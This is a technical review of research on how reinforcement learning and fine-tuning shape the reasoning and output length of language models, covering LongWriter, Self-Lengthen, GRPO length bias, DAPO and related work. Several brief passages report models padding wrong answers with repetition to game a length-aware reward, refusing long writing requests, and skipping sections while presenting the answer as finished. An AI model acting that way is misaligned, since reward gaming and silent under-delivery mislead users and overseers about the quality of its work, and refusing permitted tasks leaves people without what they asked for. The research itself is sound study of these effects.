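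Yue and colleagues compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts per problem grew. On competition problems outside the training set, 450 steps of RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 69.1% to 63.9%. RL had made correct solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

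A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25. They also tested distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, and found that it raised pass@k at every value of k. Deliberate training can therefore add ability, but in this case the ability came from a model that already had it.

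In the best-known reply, *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier RL runs had been too short and too narrow to show what the method can do. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which they replaced periodically so that learning could continue. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the starting model had been weak. The starting model had already learned long reasoning by distillation from DeepSeek's R1, so the experiment doesn't show what extended RL would add to a raw base model.

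Studies from 2026 support parts of both positions. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model failed 29 GSM8K problems that its RL-trained version solved, but solved all of them within 64 attempts. When training continued for 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the narrowing again on Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

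Earlier training may explain some of the conflict. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint and found that pass@1 and pass@32 improved. When the model first went through SFT on the same questions, RL only made it more consistent. This suggests that a model has less left to discover through RL once it has seen worked solutions.

Changing a small share of tokens can also change the length of a whole answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model with 4 billion parameters solve AIME problems. They substituted the RL-trained model's top choice of token only where it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy and nearly doubled the average response length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%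 of the gain by itself. The base model could evidently carry out most of the longer reasoning once the substituted tokens led it to do so, which favours the weak form. But fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions, so the model still had to learn where to change course.

### Evidence from agents

Most of this dispute concerns single answers, and the results may differ for agents because each action determines what they see next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a search agent on 200 questions and gave it 64 attempts at each test question. Among questions that required a second search based on the result of the first, the base model solved 77 of 100 at least once, the RL-trained agent 81, and a version trained by SFT on the same 200 questions 73. On mathematics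 without tools, RL left the number solved unchanged at 84.

The numbers are small. RL gained five of the sequential questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. The comparison with SFT is firmer, since only the RL agent could solve nine of the questions and only the SFT agent could solve one. *KARL* (2026), a report on another search agent, found that two attempts after RL beat sixteen by the base model. Sixteen is a low number, though, because base models have often needed dozens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with RL-trained models.

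*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares RL-trained agents with their base models. The trained agents did better at every number of attempts tested. To find the source of the gains, the researchers put a base model and its trained version in identical situations partway through a task and compared their next actions. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a simple grid game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose better in about two thirds of cases. It then finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

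These agents got further because they recovered from errors more often, although their individual steps were no more accurate. The compounding formula leaves out this kind of recovery. The benefit shrank when Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, and on some tasks it reversed.

They also found that the base model might plausibly have taken most of the trained agent's individual actions, but was very unlikely to produce the whole sequence. This partly supports each form of the engineering view. The individual actions were latent in the base model, but joining them into a long attempt and recovering from mistakes took training on tasks with many turns.

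### What each view predicts

In the table, "short tasks" includes short answers, and the scale view's predictions about output are less certain than those about horizon.

| Change | Scale view | Strong form: developers must build the ability | Weak form: the ability is latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same post-training | Longer horizon, perhaps longer answers | Little change in either | More latent ability, much of it hidden until post-training changes |
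| Same model, new post-training on long examples | Smaller gain than from a larger model | Large gain that keeps growing with more long examples | Large gain from few examples, then a plateau |
| Training on short tasks only | Longer horizon, as each step becomes more reliable | Little gain beyond the lengths used in training | Some gain, if short tasks bring out the same skills |

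## What limits the length of a single answer

Long output is easier to test than long-horizon ability because anyone can count the words. Experiments so far mostly support the engineering explanation for how much a model writes, though model size has a clearer effect on whether a long answer is correct.

### The 2,000-word ceiling

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eight leading models eight writing requests, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire, each at six lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. Every model's answers levelled off at around 2,000 words, although all the models could take in at least 128,000 tokens. When asked for more than 10,000 words, the models gave shorter answers on average because they refused more often.

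Output limits can't explain why the open models stopped early, since they had room for about 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped just as early, but at the time they could return only 4,096 tokens per answer, or about 3,000 English words. Bai and colleagues found no answer in this test that the limit had cut off. In a later test, Claude's answers to requests for the longest outputs had a median of 2,881 words, so the limit may have shortened them.

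Bai and colleagues suspected the fine-tuning data instead. They made three smaller sets from 180,000 chat examples, each excluding answers above a different length. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GLM-4-9B, a base model with 9 billion parameters, on each set.

| Longest answer left in the data | Share of examples left | Longest answers the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
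| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two sets differ by only 1.9% of the examples, or about 3,400 answers, yet the model's maximum answer length doubled. The same base model had been pretrained on far longer texts, but these evidently did not determine the length of its answers.

### Teaching with 6,000 long answers

Existing chat data contained almost no answers longer than this, so Bai and colleagues wrote a program, AgentWrite, to produce some. The program first prompts a model for an outline that gives each paragraph a main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words. It then prompts for one paragraph at a time, supplying the outline and everything written so far. AgentWrite increased the length of GPT-4o's output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. In a faster variant, the model wrote the paragraphs in parallel without seeing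 the others, and the coherence score dropped from 93.3 to 88.5.

AgentWrite is a scaffold that doesn't change the model itself, so GPT-4o could already write every piece of a 20,000-word text. It fell short only when it had to keep going without the scaffold.

Bai and colleagues next trained models to write a whole long answer in one generation. They used AgentWrite and GPT-4o to answer 6,000 requests, most of them from real users, with texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words. They mixed these with the 180,000 ordinary chat examples and fine-tuned two base models, GLM-4-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on the mixture, using a single machine with eight graphics processors.

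They scored length on the scale that Chen and colleagues later used. If a user requests l words and the model writes a smaller number n, the score is

$$S = 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l}{n} - 1\right)\right)$$

The penalty for writing too much is milder, and the score reaches zero at four times the requested length. The table gives results for requests of 4,000 to 20,000 words, which averaged 8,000.

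| Model | Length score | Average words written |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's chat version | 0 | 959 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's chat version | 3.8 | 1,427 |
| GPT-4o | 5.6 | 1,549 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0 | 2,399 |
| LongWriter-8B, from Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 7,630 |
| LongWriter-9B, from GLM-4-9B | 80.3 | 7,528 |

Llama gained fewer than 500 words from having nearly nine times as many parameters. For requests of 2,000 to 4,000 words, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote less than the smaller one (880 words against 1,277). The comparison with LongWriter-8B is imperfect because Bai and colleagues started from Meta's base model and replaced all of Meta's chat training with their own. In a more controlled test, they trained GLM-4-9B on the same ordinary examples but without the 6,000 long answers, and it scored zero on the longest requests.

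A round of preference optimisation, which favoured good answers of the right length, then raised LongWriter-9B's score from 80.3 to 90.3. The LongWriter models' maximum answer length was somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Bai and colleagues again attributed the limit to the training data, in which fewer than 100 answers had 20,000 words or more.

### When long examples fail

The length of the longest answer in the training data can't be the whole explanation, however. Bai and colleagues also tried instruction back-translation, in which a model is given a finished text and invents a request that the text might answer. They took 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data and fine-tuned GLM-4-9B on them. The score for the longest requests stayed at zero. They attributed this to untidy web pages in the data and to invented requests that didn't resemble those of real users.

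Another possible cause is a lack of training examples that connect the length a user asks for with the length of the answer. In a later experiment, Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, tried back-translation with other human-written texts and added a length requirement to each request. On a similar length test, this raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B from 3.4 to 58.3. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 18.5 and often repeated itself, so some base models apparently learn from such examples more easily than others. This explanation also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models learned more from 666 examples with accurate length requests than from all 6,000.

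The way developers average the training loss also affects what a model learns from long answers. They can average it within each answer first and then across answers, or across all tokens at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}}{\sum_{i} T_i}$$

Here B is the number of answers in a batch, T is the number of tokens in an answer, and ℓ is the loss on one token. Suppose a batch holds one answer of 100 tokens and one of 10,000. If developers average by answer, each token in the short answer has a weight of 1/2 × 1/100, or 0.5%, and each token in the long one has a weight of 1/2 × 1/10,000, or 0.005%, which is a hundredth as much. If they average by token, all 10,100 tokens have the same weight, so the long answer gets about 99% of the total weight.

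Bai and colleagues averaged the loss by token. They found that averaging by answer gave worse results on long tasks, but published no figures for this comparison. Every token of a long answer except the last also trains the model not to stop yet, and averaging by answer gives each of these tokens far less weight than the end-of-sequence token of a short reply. Developers also have to choose between these two averages in RL.

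### What the LongWriter experiment leaves open

Bai and colleagues varied only the data in their controlled experiment and kept the model at 9 billion parameters, so they couldn't tell whether a much larger model, fine-tuned on the same short answers, would have exceeded their length by more. The best available substitute is to compare models of different sizes from one company, since they usually get similar post-training. Quan and colleagues tested Qwen2 at two sizes on requests for 2,000 to 8,000 words. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.4 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 6.1. As with Llama, size helped a little but left almost all of the problem unsolved.

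The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on length. GPT-4o graded the texts and had also written the 6,000 training answers, so it may have favoured models that imitated its style. Bai and colleagues told it to ignore length, but model judges can fail to do so. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test in which models write planning briefs and another model marks them, the correlation between average length and score across models was 0.70, but it was 0.26 under a limit of 3,000 words. Some of the correlation is probably fair, since a longer brief can include more of what the marking scheme rewards.

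Bai and colleagues also checked coherence by measuring how well two base models could predict LongWriter's texts. Prediction improved towards the end of each text, and they took this as a sign that later parts depended on earlier ones. But repetition would also make later parts easier to predict, so this check is weak evidence of coherence. These doubts don't affect the main result, which is based on a word count.

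### A model that lengthens its own answers

Bai and colleagues had argued that a model couldn't train itself past its limit, because its own answers would all be too short. Quan and colleagues, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, found a way round this that needed neither a stronger model nor human texts. Their method, Self-Lengthen, uses two copies of one chat model, the Generator and the Extender. Each round has four steps:

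1. The Generator answers a request.
2. The Extender expands the first half of the answer. Half an answer is short enough that the model can roughly double it.
3. The Extender gets the full original answer together with the first two thirds of the expanded half, and continues from there to the end. The expanded part shows it how much detail to add. Dropping the last third keeps the text from seeming to end in the middle.
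4. The researchers train the Generator to write the longer version directly, and train the Extender to turn the short version into the long one.

They discarded texts that repeated themselves, broke off or had barely grown. Over three rounds, the average answer grew from about 1,000 words to about 8,000. Qwen2-7B's length score rose from 3.4 to 60.5, ten times the score of the 72-billion-parameter model without this training. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.5%. This is good evidence for the latent-ability view of length, because the model learned only from its own writing.

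Quan and colleagues add that Alibaba built the method into its Qwen2.5 models. Training aimed at longer output therefore probably explains at least part of Qwen2.5-7B's lead over Qwen2-7B in Chen and colleagues' tests.

### Rewarding length

Self-Lengthen and LongWriter both train models to imitate long answers. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used RL instead. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on writing requests from real users, using GRPO with three rewards and giving it no long answers to copy.

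The length reward depends on a target range, which another model estimated for each request. With n words in the answer, it is

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{low}} \le n \le L_{\text{high}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{n}{L_{\text{low}}} & \text{if } n < L_{\text{low}} \\[8pt] \dfrac{L_{\max} - n}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{high}}} & \text{if } n > L_{\text{high}} \end{cases}$$

For a 3,000-word essay, the range might be 2,700 to 3,300 words. An answer of 1,350 words then gets a reward of 0.5. Above the range, the reward falls steadily as length increases, reaching zero at a maximum length.

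A model trained on human preferences set the writing reward by scoring fluency, coherence and helpfulness. The format reward required one block of thinking followed by one answer, and penalised repetition. Without that penalty, a model could earn the length reward by repeating nearly the same paragraph. Wu and colleagues put the three rewards on a common scale within each group of attempts and gave them equal weight.

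The partial credit in the length formula matters because GRPO provides no training signal when all attempts in a group score the same. A reward of 1 inside the range and 0 outside it would give attempts of 900 and 1,200 words the same score. With partial credit, the 1,200-word attempt scores higher, so training can push the model towards longer answers from any starting point.

Wu and colleagues tracked progress on 100 writing requests, 40 of which called for more than 2,000 words. A judge model compared the answers with those of six other systems, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. A version of their system that answered directly reached about 700, while one that first planned the text in thinking tokens reached about 1,200. With that gap, the higher-rated version should win about 95% of comparisons.

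In *LongWriter*, adding GPT-4o's outlines to the start of the training answers had made almost no difference. The results may differ because imitation taught the model to produce an outline, while RL rewarded only the plans that led to better texts. The two tests also measured different things, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

More pretraining before the RL stage also helped. When Wu and colleagues trained the base model on another 30 billion tokens, mostly books, reports and academic papers, the final rating rose to about 1,400. With SFT instead of RL, the same extra pretraining raised the score only from 964 to 971. A better base model therefore helped only when the later training could make use of it. But about 1% of the extra data was reasoning from the earlier RL-trained model, so some of the gain may come from that.

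These ratings need some caution because Qwen2.5-72B was both the judge and the starting point for the writing reward. LongWriter-Zero may have learned to write what that particular judge rates highly. Wu and colleagues checked with 200 other requests and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred LongWriter-Zero to each of six strong models. Three human raters also favoured it over DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, though they called more of the comparisons ties.

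*LongWriter-Zero* describes its result as the "emergence" of long, high-quality writing. The word fits poorly if it means growth that wasn't directly rewarded. R1-Zero's responses grew under a reward for correct answers, but a third of LongWriter-Zero's training signal explicitly rewarded length. Size alone didn't produce the long answers either, since the number of parameters never changed. "Emergence" fits better if it means that training brought out a latent ability, because RL needed no long examples. The length of the planning is a more interesting case because none of the rewards set a target for it. It grew during training and then levelled off, apparently once more planning no longer improved the text.

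### Long answers that are also correct

A model can hit a word count and still write a bad answer. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on seven tasks with checkable results, at target lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. One task is to write a biography that includes every fact from a list. Another is to correct style errors in a Python program, which must still run afterwards.

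| Model | Score at 1,000 tokens | Score at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.6 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.7 | 34.3 |
| LongWriter-9B | 24.6 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 42.3 |

Larger models scored higher at every length, which is the best evidence for scale in this area. But as answers grew longer, their scores fell by about the same proportion as those of smaller models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.7 times as high as Qwen2.5-3B at 1,000 tokens and 1.6 times as high at 8,000.

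LongWriter-9B did worse than a Qwen model a third of its size. Its training in writing long essays didn't carry over to long answers with strict requirements. Its score fell by only a quarter between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, while GPT-4o's fell by more than half, but LongWriter-9B's score started so low that it had less room to fall.

A larger context window didn't solve the problem. Alibaba made versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B that could take in 1 million tokens. These versions beat the ordinary ones at output lengths of up to 4,000 tokens but did worse at 8,000.

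Xiao and colleagues also sorted the failures in 1,400 answers from Qwen3-32B, a model that thinks before it answers. Only 12% of the failures were answers of the wrong length. In 30%, the model met the easy requirements and skipped the hard ones, and in 17%, it never finished thinking and left too little room for the answer. For a newer model like this one, producing enough words had become a fairly small part of the difficulty.

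### Different lengths for the same request

Most of these studies count one answer per request. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, made each request five times and found that the length could vary widely. They asked models from 2024 and 2025 for 20,000-word texts in 100 sections. LongWriter-8B averaged 6,320 words, with a standard deviation of 2,866. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 445 words and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,198. Some models stopped early with a polite closing remark. One model, asked for 40 chapters, finished the tenth and skipped to the fortieth.

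Qwen2.5-7B still stopped after about 445 words when He and colleagues always picked the most probable token, so random sampling wasn't the main cause. They noticed that the model's attention to the instructions usually peaked at the start of each new section, and that this pattern broke down before a failure. They present this as a correlation, so the loss of attention may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

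Their remedy, GLoBo, needs no training. It blocks the end-of-sequence token until the last section, blocks phrases that sound like a farewell, and makes the next heading more likely once a section is long enough. With GLoBo, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 15,651 words on average and completed 88 of the 100 sections. A model judge rated its stories as highly as before, and human raters found GLoBo's texts more coherent than the ordinary model's.

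An unchanged model wrote 35 times as much when software prevented it from ending its answer. This strongly supports the view that its learned tendency to stop was the main limit. Quan and colleagues had also tried to force longer answers with settings such as a minimum length, but human ratings fell sharply after 2,000 words. GLoBo may do better because each heading gives the model a new topic, much as AgentWrite's outline does.

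He and colleagues report conflicting figures for LongWriter-8B. In an appendix, they say it met targets of up to 100,000 tokens and 500 sections in story writing, well above the limit of 10,000 to 20,000 words that Bai and colleagues gave for their models. But He and colleagues also report that it averaged 6,320 words and 45 sections on the 100-section task, and in another test its answers collapsed when the target passed 10,000 words. They explain elsewhere that the model often inflated its length with meaningless repetition. The 100,000-token outputs were therefore probably full of repeated text, and Bai and colleagues' estimate is the better guide to how much LongWriter can usefully write.

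### Limits and lengths in late 2026

Companies have raised the limit on answer length about thirtyfold since the LongWriter tests. *Lost in Context* (2026) lists limits of 64,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65,536 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists 128,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic lists the same limit for Claude Fable 5.2. Developers can get up to 300,000 tokens from several Claude models if they submit requests in batches.

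Anthropic estimates that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words on its current models, which split text into smaller pieces than earlier ones did. At that rate, the 128,000-token limit is about 71,000 words and the 300,000-token limit is about 167,000.

Measured lengths have grown too, though less evenly. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) asked OpenAI models for texts of more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. For essays, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced about 36,000 characters in total, GPT-4o mini 28,000, GPT-5 mini 158,000 and GPT-5 313,000. If each text had all 20 parts, GPT-5 wrote roughly 2,600 words per part and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 300. GPT-5 may have written twice as much as GPT-5 mini because it is larger, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about their training to tell. None of these studies measured how much GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude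 Fable 5.2 writes in a single answer to a request for, say, 50,000 words.

A model's architecture allows answers much longer than its official maximum. Feng and colleagues call that maximum "a trained recommendation, not an architectural cap", since a model can keep generating until its context window is full. They blocked the end-of-sequence token and had a version of Qwen2.5-7B generate 1 million tokens. They were measuring time and cost, so we can't tell from this run whether the text was worth reading.

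The cost of such an answer grows faster than its length. For each new token, the hardware has to read the model's parameters and also a stored record of all the text so far. The first amount is fixed and the second keeps growing, so the time for an answer of L tokens is

$$T = cL + dL^2$$

Feng and colleagues measured c at 5.7 thousandths of a second and d at 5.65 billionths on four Nvidia A800 processors. At those values, an answer of 128,000 tokens takes about 14 minutes, 13% longer than if the time grew in proportion to length. An answer of a million tokens takes more than three hours, about twice the proportional time. Companies charge the same price for every output token, so beyond some length an answer costs more to produce than it earns, which gives them a reason to limit answers even when the model could continue.

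## Whether long reasoning appears by itself in reinforcement learning

The best evidence for unplanned growth in response length comes from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek trained a 671-billion-parameter base model for 10,400 steps of GRPO, with no SFT and no reward for length. Responses still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

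The gains were largest on the hardest problems, where long reasoning should help most. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there.

The content of the reasoning also changed. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. If this count is a total, not adjusted for length, longer responses would raise it even if the model checked its work no more often per page. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, so this deliberate change may have contributed to the rise of "wait", a well-known sign of spontaneous reasoning.

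### A rule that favours long wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that some of this growth could come from the arithmetic of GRPO. The usual version averages by answer and not by token, so the push on each token of attempt i is

$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{T_i}$$

where A is the attempt's advantage and T its number of tokens. In the earlier example with four right attempts out of 16, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Suppose one wrong answer has 500 tokens and another has 5,000. Each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.58/500, or −0.00116, and each token of the long one gets −0.000116.

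Training discourages both a wrong answer of 500 tokens and one of 5,000, but it discourages each token of the short one ten times as strongly. That includes the end-of-sequence token, so the model learns to avoid stopping at 500 tokens much more strongly than at 5,000. Among right answers, training instead favours short ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that hard training problems produce more wrong attempts, which pushes length up until the model can solve most of the problems.

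Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation from GRPO and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each version. Responses grew longer with both as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Dividing by length therefore caused some of the growth, though some also accompanied better reasoning.

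Other experiments support the mechanism but differ on how large its effect is. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that a model trained on its own right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than one trained only on the right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as fairly minor in GRPO, because right and wrong attempts roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a later method that limits updates at the level of whole answers. The bias's effect on R1-Zero is also uncertain, because the GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length, unlike the usual version.

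### What the base model brings

The same RL training can lengthen one model's reasoning and leave another's almost unchanged. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer responses and solve more puzzles. Qwen finished with a score of about 60%, and Llama with about 30%.

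Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to four behaviors: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed them before RL and Llama mostly didn't. After fine-tuning on examples of these behaviors written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama matched Qwen under the same RL.

In control experiments, examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30% to 35% accuracy, so extra length alone did not help.

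Size helped less than one might expect. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of the habits than the small one, but it rarely abandoned a failing approach. Qwen, with 3 billion parameters, showed all four habits more often than the larger Llama. Further pretraining on web pages chosen for these habits also brought the small Llama up to Qwen's level. The choice of pretraining data evidently mattered a great deal, and that choice counts as engineering even when the later RL has no target for length.

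DeepSeek's own base model had a head start of this kind, so R1-Zero's habits did not come entirely from RL. Liu and colleagues gave the base model 500 mathematics problems before any RL and found responses containing "Aha", "wait" and proposals to check the work. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pretraining data included many reasoning traces, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not add these answers deliberately.

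Accuracy can also rise without longer reasoning. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, applied RL directly to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its score on 500 MATH problems rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but its responses shrank and then grew back without exceeding their original length. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" became no more common. Yeo and colleagues suspected that the model was too small, or had seen too many short solutions in pretraining. Their limit of 4,096 tokens also left little room for longer responses.

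### When length runs away

Yeo and colleagues saw the opposite problem in models they had first fine-tuned on long reasoning from a stronger model. When the only reward was 1 for a correct answer, responses grew until they hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens and ended before reaching an answer. Accuracy eventually fell almost to zero.

The researchers addressed this with a reward that depends on both correctness and length. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, but shorter right answers earn more than longer ones, and longer wrong answers lose less than shorter ones. GRPO's averaging produces the same pattern by accident, but here the researchers choose how large the differences are. This reward made length and accuracy more stable. When they instead gave longer right answers a higher reward, response length grew uncontrollably.

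A model could exploit the new reward by repeating itself to lengthen its wrong answers, and with enough training it did so on hard problems. Penalizing repeated phrases reduced this padding and improved test scores.

### The settings behind a successful run

*DAPO* shows how much such choices can matter. It starts with Qwen2.5-32B and ordinary GRPO, which reached 30 on AIME, while DeepSeek's own RL recipe had reached 47 on the same base model. It then adds changes one at a time.

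| Change, added to those above it | AIME score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore attempts cut off by the length limit | 36 |
| Asymmetric clipping | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41 |
| Averaging the loss by token | 42 |
| Discard groups with equal scores | 50 |

The total gain of 20 points came without a larger base model. This total is more reliable than the separate gains, because the order of the changes affects how much each one appears to contribute.

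**Asymmetric clipping** lets rare tokens become common faster. RL software often makes several updates from one batch of attempts. Clipping stops rewarding a token further once its probability has risen by a set fraction, usually 20%, since the model wrote the batch. A token with a probability of 1% can then reach only about 1.2%, while one at 90% has no effective limit. Common tokens crowd out rare ones, and the attempts in a group become nearly identical. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28% and kept the lower limit at 20% so that rare tokens would not disappear.

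The difference between the two limits compounds over batches. If clipping held exactly, a token would need at least 13 batches to become ten times as likely under the old limit and 10 under the new one. This matters for long reasoning because the words that begin a second attempt at a problem may be rare at first. DeepSeek used a much higher clipping value in the first RL stage of R1, 10 instead of 0.2. It reports that low values hurt performance and high ones risk instability.

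**Averaging by token** gives long attempts their full weight, as it does in SFT, so training can also properly punish long stretches of gibberish. *DAPO* reports that this change added only one point but made length grow in a healthier way.

**The overlong penalty** replaces a sudden cutoff with a slope. For an answer of n tokens, the team added this amount to the reward:

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } n \le 16{,}384 \\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - n}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < n \le 20{,}480 \\[8pt] -1 & \text{if } n > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

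A correct answer normally earned 1, but one that was 18,432 tokens long earned 0.5. Before this change, sound reasoning that ran slightly over the limit could receive the same reward as a wrong answer, so the model got little information about what it had done wrong.

**Removing the KL penalty** gives the model more freedom to change. The penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older RL method that GRPO simplifies, developers usually apply the penalty at every token, so a 10,000-token answer accumulates about ten times as much as a 1,000-token answer that differs equally from the reference at each step. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this can keep responses from growing. DeepSeek used a small penalty in a different form and replaced the reference copy every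 400 steps, while *DAPO* removed the penalty altogether. In Yeo and colleagues' run from the base model, length rose while the divergence fell, so the penalty may have been pulling the model back towards the longer responses it originally gave.

**Raising the length limit in stages** avoids spending compute on long attempts before the model can use them. Yeo and colleagues trained with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, using the same number of training samples each time. The 8,000-token limit gave the best results, and they concluded that a model may need more training to use a longer limit. This is a reason to start with a short limit and extend it later, though they didn't test a staged schedule. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's limit during training but didn't do a parallel run at the old limit, so it's unclear how much of the later gain came from the change.

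### Raising the ceiling or getting there sooner

A setting that helps after a day of training may make no difference after a month. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time separating the two cases. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and fitted its success rate R at compute C to the curve

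$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two recipes start at 30% and have a B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 52% and makes half its gain in 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 61% and takes 3,000 hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 hours the first leads 41% to 38%, but after 16,000 hours the second leads 56% to 51%. Researchers who ran only a short experiment would have picked the wrong recipe unless they had fitted the curve.

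Khatri and colleagues found that the type of loss and the batch size could move the ceiling. Two alternatives to the *DAPO* loss raised it substantially. One of them, CISPO, limits how much weight a token can get but keeps every token in the update, whereas ordinary clipping drops some. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer also raised the estimated ceiling, from 52% to 61%. It reduced a mismatch between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model on them, which compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

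The averaging rule, the scaling of advantages, the order of the training problems and length penalties mostly changed how fast the model learned. So the averaging rule can strongly affect how long answers become, with little effect on the accuracy the model can eventually reach. This is consistent with Dr. GRPO, which shortened wrong answers without reducing accuracy.

The final recipe, ScaleRL, still needed a length control, which inserted a phrase telling the model to stop and answer when its reasoning ran too long. A curve fitted to performance over the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. A larger model trained with the same recipe had a higher performance ceiling, so model size and engineering both raised the ceiling.

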